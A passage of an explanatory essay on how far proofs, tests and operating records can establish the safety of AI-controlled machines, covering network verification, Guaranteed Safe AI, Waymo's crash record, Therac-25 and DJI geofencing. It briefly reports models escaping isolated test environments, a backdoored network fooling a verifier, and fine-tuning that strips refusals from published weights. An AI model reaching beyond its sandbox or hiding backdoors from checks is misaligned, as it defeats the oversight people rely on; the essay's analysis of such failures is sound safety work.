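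Each network contains 300 simple units that pass a number on if it is positive and output zero if it isn't. With two cases per unit, a brute-force check would have to cover 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or more than 10⁹⁰. Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, and can often finish without splitting most of them. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that most of the networks would never advise "no turn needed" when another aircraft was approaching from straight ahead within a certain range of distances. For some other properties, the method found situations in which a network gave the wrong advice.

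Later methods handle much larger networks. In 2022 the organisers of an annual verification competition added VGG-16, an image-recognition network with about 138 million adjustable numbers. But the properties to be proved concern small changes to the pixels of particular images. A proof that the network still recognises one photograph of a hand after a slight change in brightness doesn't show that it recognises hands in general. Nobody has written a specification for "recognises hands" that a verifier could check, because it would have to define which possible images contain a hand.

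The models that control recent robots often have billions of adjustable numbers. Hatfield-Dodds thinks language models of that size, though small by current standards, are still far too large for existing tools to verify usefully. He also warns against treating the numbers in a computer as exact.

Computers round the results of arithmetic. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore prove something about a network slightly different from the one that runs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to find images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had "proved" that it would classify them correctly. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Dániel Zombori and colleagues, 2021) showed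 that an attacker could build a network with a hidden trigger that a leading verifier missed.

These were deliberate attacks, and rounding would rarely cause trouble by chance. Engineers can also build verifiers that allow for the largest possible rounding error, but these are slower and reject more often. Someone who relies on a proof therefore has to know whether the verifier that produced it allowed for rounding error.

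### A true proof on an icy road

Most proofs about the physical world depend on a number that somebody has measured or assumed. Consider a car that has to stop for a pedestrian. The road can slow the car with a force of at most μ times its weight, where μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how well the tyres grip. If the car brakes as hard as the grip allows, it slows down at a rate of μg, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. From a speed of v, it stops after a distance of

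d = v²/(2μg)

Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour, and the engineers assume that μ is at least 0.3. Dry asphalt usually gives about 0.7, so this assumption leaves a margin for rain. The braking distance is at most 100/(2 × 0.3 × 9.81), or 17 metres from the moment the brakes act. The mass of the car cancels out, so the number of passengers doesn't affect the result.

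On ice, the friction coefficient μ may be 0.1. The car then needs 51 metres to stop, so it hits a pedestrian 17 metres ahead at about 8.2 metres per second, or 29 kilometres per hour.

The proof correctly established that the car stops within 17 metres if friction is at least 0.3, but friction on ice is lower than that. Checking the proof again or using a better verifier would not have protected the pedestrian.

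### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed criticism of the approach. Dickson first argues that proofs are about symbols in a simplified description of the world, and "will not be guarantees about the world itself". He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the rover would land successfully on Mars or that a transistor would not fail on the way down.

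*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but proposes using a model that deliberately overestimates danger by allowing for everything that can happen and some things that can't. Such a model doesn't have to be exact. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows exactly what the temperature will be.

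For the car, the engineers could assume only that μ lies somewhere between 0.1 and 1. The proof would then cover the icy road, but even in summer the car would have to keep 51 metres clear or slow to 5.8 metres per second, about 21 kilometres per hour, to stop within 17 metres. Somebody would also have to establish that 0.1 is low enough, since μ can fall to about 0.05 on wet ice, which doubles the distance to 102 metres. Only measurements on real roads can show how low friction gets, so Dickson is right that the certainty of the proof doesn't extend to the road. The reply does show that engineers can get by with much less than a perfect description.

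While the machine runs, engineers can also check for signs that their model of the physical world is wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* illustrates this technique, called runtime monitoring, with a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The robot learned in a simulation, and the soft rubber on its bat was the hardest thing to model. The engineers represented the rubber with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody has proved how far the springs can differ from real rubber, but a monitor could compare the ball's actual path with the predicted one and switch to a backup controller if they diverged.

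A monitor helps only if it detects the problem early enough. If the car first detects the ice after half a second of braking, it has covered 4.9 metres and is still moving at 9.5 metres per second. The monitor can then signal that the proof doesn't apply, but the car still needs another 46 metres to stop. An outside thermometer that makes the car slow down before it reaches the ice would be far more useful, although it would also slow the car on many cold, dry roads.

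Dickson finds rough estimates of failure rates reasonable but objects to promises that a complex system will never fail. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a proved upper bound on the probability of failure lies between the two. Suppose the makers of the car have good evidence that, on days above 5 degrees, friction falls below 0.3 on at most one trip in 10,000. Then, on those days, the car might need more than 17 metres to stop on at most one trip in 10,000. The proof derives this limit from the friction figure, which has to come from observation.

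He also suspects that any guarantee will cover only short periods. The reply is that a short period can be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting an AI system operate for a fixed time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it for another period. If a backup controller can take over, the verifier needs to look only far enough ahead to confirm that the backup can still recover. For the car, that is at least the time it takes to stop completely, which is 3.4 seconds when μ is 0.3 and 10.2 seconds on ice.

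Dickson also objects that predicting what a machine will do requires knowing the present state of everything that matters, and nobody can measure all of it. For many machines, it is a convincing reply that engineers can allow for uncertainty without knowing every detail. If the speedometer may be wrong by half a metre per second, they can calculate with 10.5 metres per second instead of 10, which adds 1.7 metres to the stopping distance.

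The same method fails where small differences grow quickly. After a glass shatters on the kitchen floor, the possible positions of a splinter soon cover the whole room, and a proof that allowed for all of them would rule out walking there barefoot. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore recommends the approach for fields that science understands well and where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as managing an electricity grid.

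### A machine that makes DNA

Biology is the hardest case for a world model. Dickson argues that nobody should expect a provably safe DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA molecules from a sequence the user enters. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports his argument that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire body, molecule by molecule.

Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection to Tegmark and Omohundro. By his account, they want synthesisers to prove that each piece of DNA is safe for humans, which he compares to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Researchers don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

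Dalrymple and colleagues credit Tegmark and Omohundro with a narrower idea, a synthesiser that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. This is far more realistic. Engineers could give the machine a list of known pathogens and have it refuse any order that matches part of a listed sequence. The software only has to compare strings of letters, so proving that it does this correctly is quite feasible. The engineers would also have to show that the machine's chemical part can't run without the software's approval and adds only the letters the software specifies.

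The guarantee would be strong, but it would not cover pathogens missing from the list, including new ones, and it would depend on how the software defines a match.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a more ambitious test that needs no list. To infect a person, a virus has to get into human cells. A verifier could pair each protein encoded by the virus's genes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether the viral protein could help the virus enter. This requires a model of a tiny patch of cell surface rather than a whole body. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would overestimate danger, since it would also reject useful gene therapies designed to enter cells.

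According to the essay, the complete scheme is beyond current abilities. Making a reliable prediction for even one pair of proteins is already difficult, and the test would have to be right about every pair. The test also covers only infection, so it would miss toxins, which can kill without a virus entering a cell. For now, the list is the version engineers could build.

### Moving the difficulty into the model

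Hatfield-Dodds's more general complaint about Guaranteed Safe AI is that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Its supporters now have to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

The braking proof supports him. The algebra takes one line, and nearly all the work lies in finding out how slippery roads are.

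Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because a road engineer who reads "μ is at least 0.3" can object that the car will be sold in Norway, where icy roads can be more slippery than that. Makers who trained a neural network to brake and tested it in California would be relying on the same assumption without writing it down. But writing an assumption down helps only if somebody checks it, and a formal proof may make people less inclined to check.

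How much this matters depends on the system. Dalrymple and colleagues list household robots among the possible uses of their approach, with a specification that no harm comes to people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is more cautious, describing the approach as less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do. It also describes the approach as unpromising for chatbots, because conversation is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

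The kitchen arm falls between these cases. Engineers can write a usable model of how fast a hand moves and prove that the blade will stop in time, but they have no comparable model of everything an owner might do with a pan of oil, or of which guests are allergic to celery.

### Consulting the most pessimistic plausible theory

Engineers who can't settle on one world model can use many and track how probable each one is. Yoshua Bengio, who also contributed to the 2024 proposal, examined this option with colleagues in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their AI system would assign a probability to each of a set of theories about the world before seeing any data, then update these probabilities as observations arrive. Before each action, a guardrail would estimate the risk of harm and block the action if the risk was too high.

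Bengio and colleagues look for plausible theories that predict a high risk, because the average risk over all the theories, weighted by their probabilities, can be far too low if the true theory currently looks unlikely.

Their argument rests on a fact about evidence. A true theory can lose credibility through bad luck, but it is unlikely to lose very much. If its probability at the start is p, then the chance that its probability *ever* falls to δp or lower is at most δ, however many observations arrive. So if the guardrail considers every theory T whose current probability P(T | data) is at least δp, the true theory is always among them, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In that case,

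true risk of an action ≤ the highest risk that any of these theories predicts for it.

A simplified version of the braking example has two theories, "the road is dry" and "the road is icy". Ice starts with a probability of 0.02, and the car's engineers choose a δ of 0.05. The cautious estimate therefore includes any theory with a current probability of at least 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. After some readings, the probability of ice falls to 0.004. If the car is sure to hit a pedestrian on ice and almost sure to stop on a dry road, the average risk is about 0.4 percent. But ice is still above the threshold, so the cautious estimate is 100 percent and the guardrail makes the car slow down. If a few more readings bring the probability of ice below 0.001, the car can speed up again.

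If the road is icy, there is at most a 5 percent chance that misleading readings will ever push the ice hypothesis below the threshold. A carmaker would want a much smaller δ, and the car would then have to guard against unlikely dangers for longer.

The bound doesn't require the observations to be independent, which matters because a robot's own actions affect what it sees next. If the observations are independent and conditions stay the same, Bengio and colleagues prove a stronger result. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one, provided the data can distinguish it from the alternatives. The guardrail can then be less conservative.

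These results depend on several assumptions:

- The true theory is in the set and has a starting probability above zero.
- The system calculates the probabilities correctly.
- It finds the most pessimistic of the plausible theories.
- It has a usable definition of harm.

The first assumption is open to Hatfield-Dodds's objection. If the car's set of theories covers dry and icy roads but not spilled diesel, the bound doesn't apply to a road with diesel on it. Engineers can add more theories, but then each one has to start with a smaller probability. With a million equally likely theories and a δ of 0.05, the bound has to account for every theory with a probability above one in 20 million, and at least one of them will usually predict a disaster.

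The second assumption is also hard to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that exact calculations of this kind are usually too slow. Neural networks can approximate them, and the approximation should improve with more computing power, but the guarantee then depends on the size of the remaining error. Bengio and colleagues present their work as theory and list turning it into a practical guardrail as an open problem.

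### What the British programme has delivered

The largest attempt to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, and Ammann now directs it. Ammann recalls in the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original goal was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade others to use powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

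Physical systems were central to that goal. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announcement *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* said that nine British teams would develop quantitative guarantees for fields such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled the planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The first-round projects continue to their scheduled end.

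By late 2026 the programme had produced mostly groundwork. ARIA lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, many of them about mathematical languages for describing uncertain systems. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. The main product, an open-source set of tools that AI agents can use to write models and proofs, was still being built. Eight new projects, with £22 million between them, are testing whether AI can prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. ARIA reports no robot, vehicle or other machine that operates under a guarantee from the programme, which is due to end in 2027.

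The change of course means that the programme has put off the demonstration that would have been the best answer to Dickson. It isn't evidence that proofs about physical machines can't work. Ammann gives two reasons for the change, the pace of AI progress and the fading prospect of an international agreement on gatekeepers, and her plan still includes medical devices and transport as later targets.

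The cybersecurity work may still prevent some physical harm. Dalrymple's preferred first demonstration was a verified firewall, a program that controls which messages may pass between networks. Power grids, waterworks and air traffic control now use the internet to send messages that once travelled through dedicated wires, and a firewall without exploitable flaws would make it harder for an attacker to reach these systems. The proof would cover which messages get through, but not what pumps at a waterworks do when an authorised engineer sends the wrong command.

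## What testing and operating records can establish

Even when nobody can prove that a machine is safe, its makers can run it and count the accidents. In the invented trial of the kitchen arm, 30,000 hours without a cut supported a claim, with 95 percent confidence, of a rate below one cut per 10,000 hours. The same calculation works for cars and aircraft, but the testing takes too long to be feasible when the target accident rate is very low.

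### A record with no accidents

Suppose every hour of use carries the same chance p of an accident, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect any other. The chance of n hours without an accident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

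p ≈ 3/n

For the kitchen arm, the rule gives a limit of 3/30,000, or 1 failure in 10,000. For a car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it gives a limit of three failures per million miles at 95 percent confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues estimated one per million for such a car, but that limit holds with only 63 percent confidence.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to deaths on American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show that driverless cars do no worse, their makers would need 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries requires only 3.9 million miles without one.

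A single death during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the required distance to 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars caused 20 percent fewer deaths, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of confirming it.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft have to meet a much lower limit. A failure that would prevent a safe landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the entire working life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put this at about one failure per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take some 340,000 years with one aircraft or 340 years with a thousand. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued in 1993 that testing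 alone can't establish such rates.

Engineers get around this by also examining how the system works. Suppose that after a thorough examination they are 95 percent confident that it contains no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a period of testing without failure then makes it likely that the system will run for another ten times as long without failing. Without the examination, the chance that it will run for even the same length of time again is only about 50 percent. Ten thousand hours of tests can thus support 100,000 hours of flying in the first year, and that year's record can support the next. The earliest passengers run a greater risk than later ones. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to building confidence this way from tests alone, but accepts it when the engineers have good reason for their initial confidence.

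Engineers could have such a reason for the kitchen arm's simple braking controller. They don't have one for the AI model, because nobody understands its internal workings well enough to rule out faults. Claims about the model itself therefore depend much more on its record.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

The best record of any AI-controlled machine among the public comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company of Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo reports, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

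| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |

The percentages imply that Waymo had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had over 1,000, and three crashes causing serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. With only three such crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent because of chance alone. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

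The figures for human drivers come from police records for the same counties. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because, in these figures, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The researchers also raise the human injury rate because roughly 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

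The human drivers include people who are drunk or distracted, and people in old cars. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, suggests that old cars explain little of the difference. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. There is no matching figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

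Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed papers, and the company releases its crash and mileage data so that outsiders can repeat the calculations. The latest paper, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that the paper found 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, close to the 93 percent in the current data.

Deaths are still too rare to compare. By June, Waymo's cars had driven just under the 275 million miles that the test requires even of a record with no deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three over that distance. In August 2026, a Waymo was involved in a fatal crash in Dallas when another car hit a man and knocked him into the Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). A count that ignores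 fault would include this crash even if the Waymo could have done nothing to avoid it.

### Recalls that injury figures did not predict

Waymo has issued a series of recalls despite its low injury rate. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could pass school buses that had stopped with flashing red lights. Waymo had already updated the software, but The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known violations happened after the update. In Austin, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. In November 2026 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began examining whether the fix had failed. Waymo says it has received no citations for school bus violations since March.

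SFist (2026) reports that Waymo issued a recall in May 2026 because its cars had driven into flooded areas, and soon afterwards took them off freeways because of problems in construction zones. In June it recalled all 3,871 cars that used its fifth-generation system because they could drive into closed freeway lanes at speed, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. After that recall, Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* criticised the company's pattern of unsuccessful repairs. By October the cars were on freeways again, and they entered closed lanes eleven times in about six weeks. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, citing the company's filings, reports that three of these cases came after Waymo had restricted where the cars could go. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways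 across the country and recalled all 4,488 cars.

None of the eleven cases led to a collision or an injury. But by the exact form of the formula above (3/n is accurate only for larger n), eleven harmless entries show only that fewer than about 24 percent of such entries injure someone. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it can't narrow this estimate.

### What has to stay the same

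A rate measured in the past applies to the future only under certain assumptions:

- **The software stays the same.** Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, because the record of each version alone would be too short for most comparisons. An update can make a car better or worse than its predecessors.
- **Conditions stay similar.** Thirty thousand hours of testing might come from 1,000 new kitchen arms that each run for 30 hours. They would reveal nothing about brakes that have worn down over three years.
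- **Accidents are independent.** A hundred cars with the same software share the same flaws, so a storm that floods a city could lead many of them into deep water in one evening. A dry year would add millions of miles to the record but no evidence about floods.
- **Nobody is trying to cause an accident.** An attacker looks for the conditions in which the machine fails, however rare they are in ordinary use. Blurred camera images greatly increased the failures of Robocurve's robots, and somebody could blur a camera with a smear of grease.

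Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers have to choose their tests at random from the situations the machine will really meet, and recognise every failure. For a kitchen robot, the trial must include toddlers, wet floors and guests with allergies about as often as they will occur in the homes where it is used.

### Simulated and staged accidents

Most miles are uneventful, so developers try to save time by testing only the dangerous moments. The accident rate per mile is a sum over all the kinds of situation that a car can meet:

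accident rate = Σ fᵢ × qᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often situation i occurs per mile, and qᵢ is the chance that it ends in an accident. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car once every 100,000 miles. Simulating this 10,000 times gives developers as many examples as a billion miles of driving. They can also stage it on a test track with a dummy, which uses real brakes and tyres but allows far fewer repetitions.

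These methods estimate q, but estimating f still requires data from real roads. The calculated rate omits any situation that nobody thought to include, however dangerous. *Tiền Phong* describes one from May 2026, in which a Waymo correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. A simulation that kept the officer in plain view would not have revealed the fault. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from an American research workshop, notes that testers lack adequate measures of how much their tests cover.

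Simulation is most valuable for studying deaths, for which real-world data is scarcest. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal new kinds of accident, such as a driverless car dragging a pedestrian it has failed to detect underneath.

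The result can also depend on the choice of comparison. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a tall car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. According to *Es hatte noch gebremst* (2026), a German news report, the Waymo braked from about 16 miles per hour to 6 before the impact, and Waymo's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 miles per hour.

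That supports a claim about reaction and braking, but a careful driver might have approached more slowly. Braking from 16 to 6 miles per hour takes about as much distance as stopping from just under 15, so a car that approached at 14 and braked the same way would have stopped before reaching the child. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports that NHTSA is examining whether the Waymo drove cautiously enough for a school area. A simulation that starts at 16 miles per hour can't determine that.

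### A low average with a certain injury inside it

An average injury rate can stay low even if a machine injures someone every time a certain rare situation arises. If Waymo's cars had such a flaw and the situation arose once every 100 million miles, their rate of injury crashes would rise from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. Over the whole record, the flaw would add two or three crashes to about 180, too few to distinguish from chance.

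A kitchen robot arm that cut every toddler who came near it could pass a long trial in homes without toddlers. Even a perfectly representative trial can't show that a harm is impossible. After n independent trials without harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n, which never reaches zero.

The usual reply is that people accept low measured rates of harm from other technologies. Americans keep driving although about 40,000 people die on their roads each year. Regulators approve medicines after clinical trials. If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none has liver failure, the 3/n rule shows only that fewer than one patient in 1,000 will, but doctors may still prescribe the drug for a serious disease. By this standard, Waymo's record strongly supports using its cars on the streets where it has measured them. Human drivers would have had about 55 more crashes with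 serious injuries or deaths over the same distance. Waymo also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that introducing slightly safer cars early would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

However, people may not accept the same rate from a machine as from a human driver. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought a tenfold improvement "nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he expected that even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. If the public demands cars that are 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, the safety target approaches the one for aircraft, and no company could confirm that a car meets it just by driving the cars.

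Aviation combines a low accident rate with a system for correcting faults. Airlines report incidents promptly, investigators look for the causes, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. Waymo's recalls can improve its cars in the same way, but after the school-bus update, someone still had to check whether the cars stopped for school buses.

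## Why a limit verified in one deployment may not hold in another

A safety check covers one deployment of a machine. Another copy may have a different tool, different settings or different people around it, and differences like these can invalidate the check, as can a software update.

### Verifying the application instead of the robot

Manufacturers often sell light robot arms with rounded edges as "collaborative robots". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) avoids the term because engineers can verify only a whole application as collaborative. An application includes the robot, its gripper or tool, the objects it handles, the program for its task and the machinery around it. The standard also sets requirements for the layout and lighting of the robot's workspace. A robot arm on its own counts only as "partly completed machinery".

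The same robot arm can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. ISO contrasts a robot that handles a box of paper tissues with one that handles a hot metal bolt, which is smaller and lighter but can burn someone. Zanella and colleagues warn that people who believe a collaborative robot is safe by design may not add the protection its job requires.

In a factory, the company that installs the robot can check the whole application. A family that buys a robot arm for its kitchen has no installer to do this, and the standard doesn't apply to consumer products. The standard also doesn't cover the hazards of processing food, so it would only partly cover the same arm in a canteen.

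Checking one copy can be enough if the copies and their uses hardly differ. A kettle is used in much the same way in every kitchen, so its maker only needs to test a few. A robotic kitchen arm picks up whatever fits its gripper, which varies between kitchens, so a limit verified in one kitchen may not hold in another.

### A longer knife and a heavier pot

The kitchen arm that moved at 1 metre per second had to start stopping when a walking person was 1.57 metres away. Suppose engineers verify this distance in an open test kitchen, with one knife and no other load. The maker then sells 10,000 arms with the same software, and their owners make some ordinary changes:

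| Change | Assumption that fails | What the arm now needs |
|---|---|---|
| A knife 10 centimetres longer | The blade ends where the software expects | 1.67 metres |
| A heavy pot that halves the arm's braking | The brakes slow the arm by 2 metres per second squared | 2.62 metres |
| A child who runs at 3 metres per second | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second | 2.55 metres |
| A doorway 1 metre from the chopping board | The sensors can detect a person 1.57 metres away | A top speed of 0.59 metres per second |

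None of these changes affects the AI model, the safety controller's program or the logic of the proof. But if the safety controller still triggers a stop at 1.57 metres, the arm with the pot hits the walking person at about 0.56 metres per second.

The engineers could instead verify the arm for the worst combination. With the long knife, the heavy pot and the running child, the arm would have to begin braking at 4.4 metres. One check would cover many more kitchens, but the arm would stop far more often.

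Alternatively, the arm could check some of the assumptions itself. It could weigh each load before moving it, and accept only knives with a chip in the handle that identifies their length. The arm could then slow down only for heavy loads. The engineers would also have to verify the scale and the chip reader, and neither would detect a second blade taped to the gripper.

### Reused software without the old interlocks

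Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a machine that treats cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses. These caused deaths and serious injuries, from a fleet of only eleven machines (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped build two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Their computers only made them more convenient to use, and both models kept the usual hardware interlocks, devices that prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous state. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and reused some of the earlier software, but decided not to duplicate all of the interlocks.

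The Therac-20 later turned out to contain the same software error that had contributed to the deaths of patients in Tyler, Texas. Its interlocks had limited the consequences, and nobody had been hurt. The older model's good record was therefore evidence about the software and interlocks together, but AECL carried over only the software. Leveson and Turner conclude that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used."

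The same could happen with a robot. A model that sometimes pushes too hard might never hurt anyone while controlling an arm with weak motors, and its developer might take the lack of injuries as a reason to install it on a stronger arm.

AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors, partly on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure. A manager later said the software had 2,700 hours of testing, by which he meant hours of use. Even if all those hours had been free of faults, the 3/n rule would show only that failures occurred less than once in 900 hours.

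Repairing a single fault didn't make the machines safe either. AECL modified the Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, in September 1985 after an overdose in Canada. Leveson and Turner report that in December a patient there developed striped burns on her hip after treatment. When the hospital asked about a possible overdose, AECL replied that one was impossible. In 1987 AECL recalled the machines for extensive changes, including hardware safeguards.

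Hardware safeguards can depend on software. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warns that computers often control the hardware backups that remain. An engineer who relies on a physical limit should therefore check that it still works when the computer sends the wrong command.

### A barrier that became a warning

A manufacturer can also remove a limit from machines it has already sold. The Chinese drone maker DJI introduced "geofencing" in 2013, which used a drone's position to keep it out of restricted areas. On 13 January 2025, DJI began to show its former no-fly zones in the United States as "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI, 2025). According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas*, the app displays a warning but no longer stops the drone from flying over places such as airports, nuclear power plants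 and wildfires.

The drones kept the same motors, batteries and navigation equipment. But after the update, no one could claim that such a drone *could not* fly into an airport, only that its pilot would probably heed a warning. Operators had to connect the app to the internet and accept the update, so for a while two drones of the same model may have had different limits.

DJI defends the change by arguing that aviation regulators hold operators responsible for their flights and have not required geofencing. It also says the old system delayed emergency services, which sometimes had to wait for DJI to unlock a zone after the authorities had approved the flight. DJI adds that similar changes in Europe produced "no evidence of increased risk", but it gives no figures.

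The delays are a good reason to exempt some pilots from the no-fly zones, but they don't show that every pilot needed an exemption. Whether or not DJI was right to remove the zones, a safety case that relied on them would also have relied on DJI keeping them. The update would not have removed a range limit set by a small battery.

### Changes by owners and mistakes in settings

Owners make changes that the manufacturer doesn't know about. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can keep a copy and train it further. The developer can't recall that copy or force its owner to install an update. Further training can quickly undo a model's learned refusal of harmful requests, while gaps in its knowledge left by filtering the training data have lasted longer. The owner can also run the model without the separate program that checked its outputs. Tests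 of the original are therefore weak evidence of what a modified copy will do.

A robot's owner may have good reasons to unlock its software, such as repairs, research or a task the maker didn't think of. But full access to the kitchen arm would also let someone replace its model, raise its speed limit or turn off a sensor that stops the arm too often. A determined owner can also remove a mechanical stop, but that takes tools and more effort.

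Some limits fail because of a mistake in the settings. In 2026, several AI developers reported that their models had reached outside systems during tests that were meant to be isolated.

A robot's settings can also be wrong in simpler ways. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 standard requires a reduced-speed function with a limit no higher than 250 millimetres per second. If an installer types an extra zero when entering 250, the limit becomes 2,500 millimetres per second. The function still works as designed, but it allows ten times the permitted speed. For this reason, ISO requires engineers to verify the settings of safety functions as well as the functions themselves.

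### What a verifier needs to know about each copy

To extend a guarantee from the test kitchen to another arm, a verifier has to establish that the same assumptions hold there. This requires answers to several questions:

- Which model is the arm running, and with which standing instructions?
- Which version of the firmware, the built-in software that runs the motors and safety controller, does it have?
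- Which limits are active, and what are their values?
- Which tools and loads does it handle, and do its brakes and sensors still work as they did in the test?
- Where does it work, and who may come near it?

The arm's computer can report the answers to the first three questions, but an altered computer could give the same answers as an unaltered one, so the verifier needs a reason to believe the report.

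A digital signature helps with part of this. The manufacturer signs each approved file with a secret key, and the arm accepts a file only if the signature is valid. A valid signature shows that the file came from someone with the key and that nobody has changed it since. But an old version with a known fault still has a valid signature, so the arm also has to reject outdated versions.

Hardware attestation can show which files a machine has actually loaded. In the kitchen arm it might work like this:

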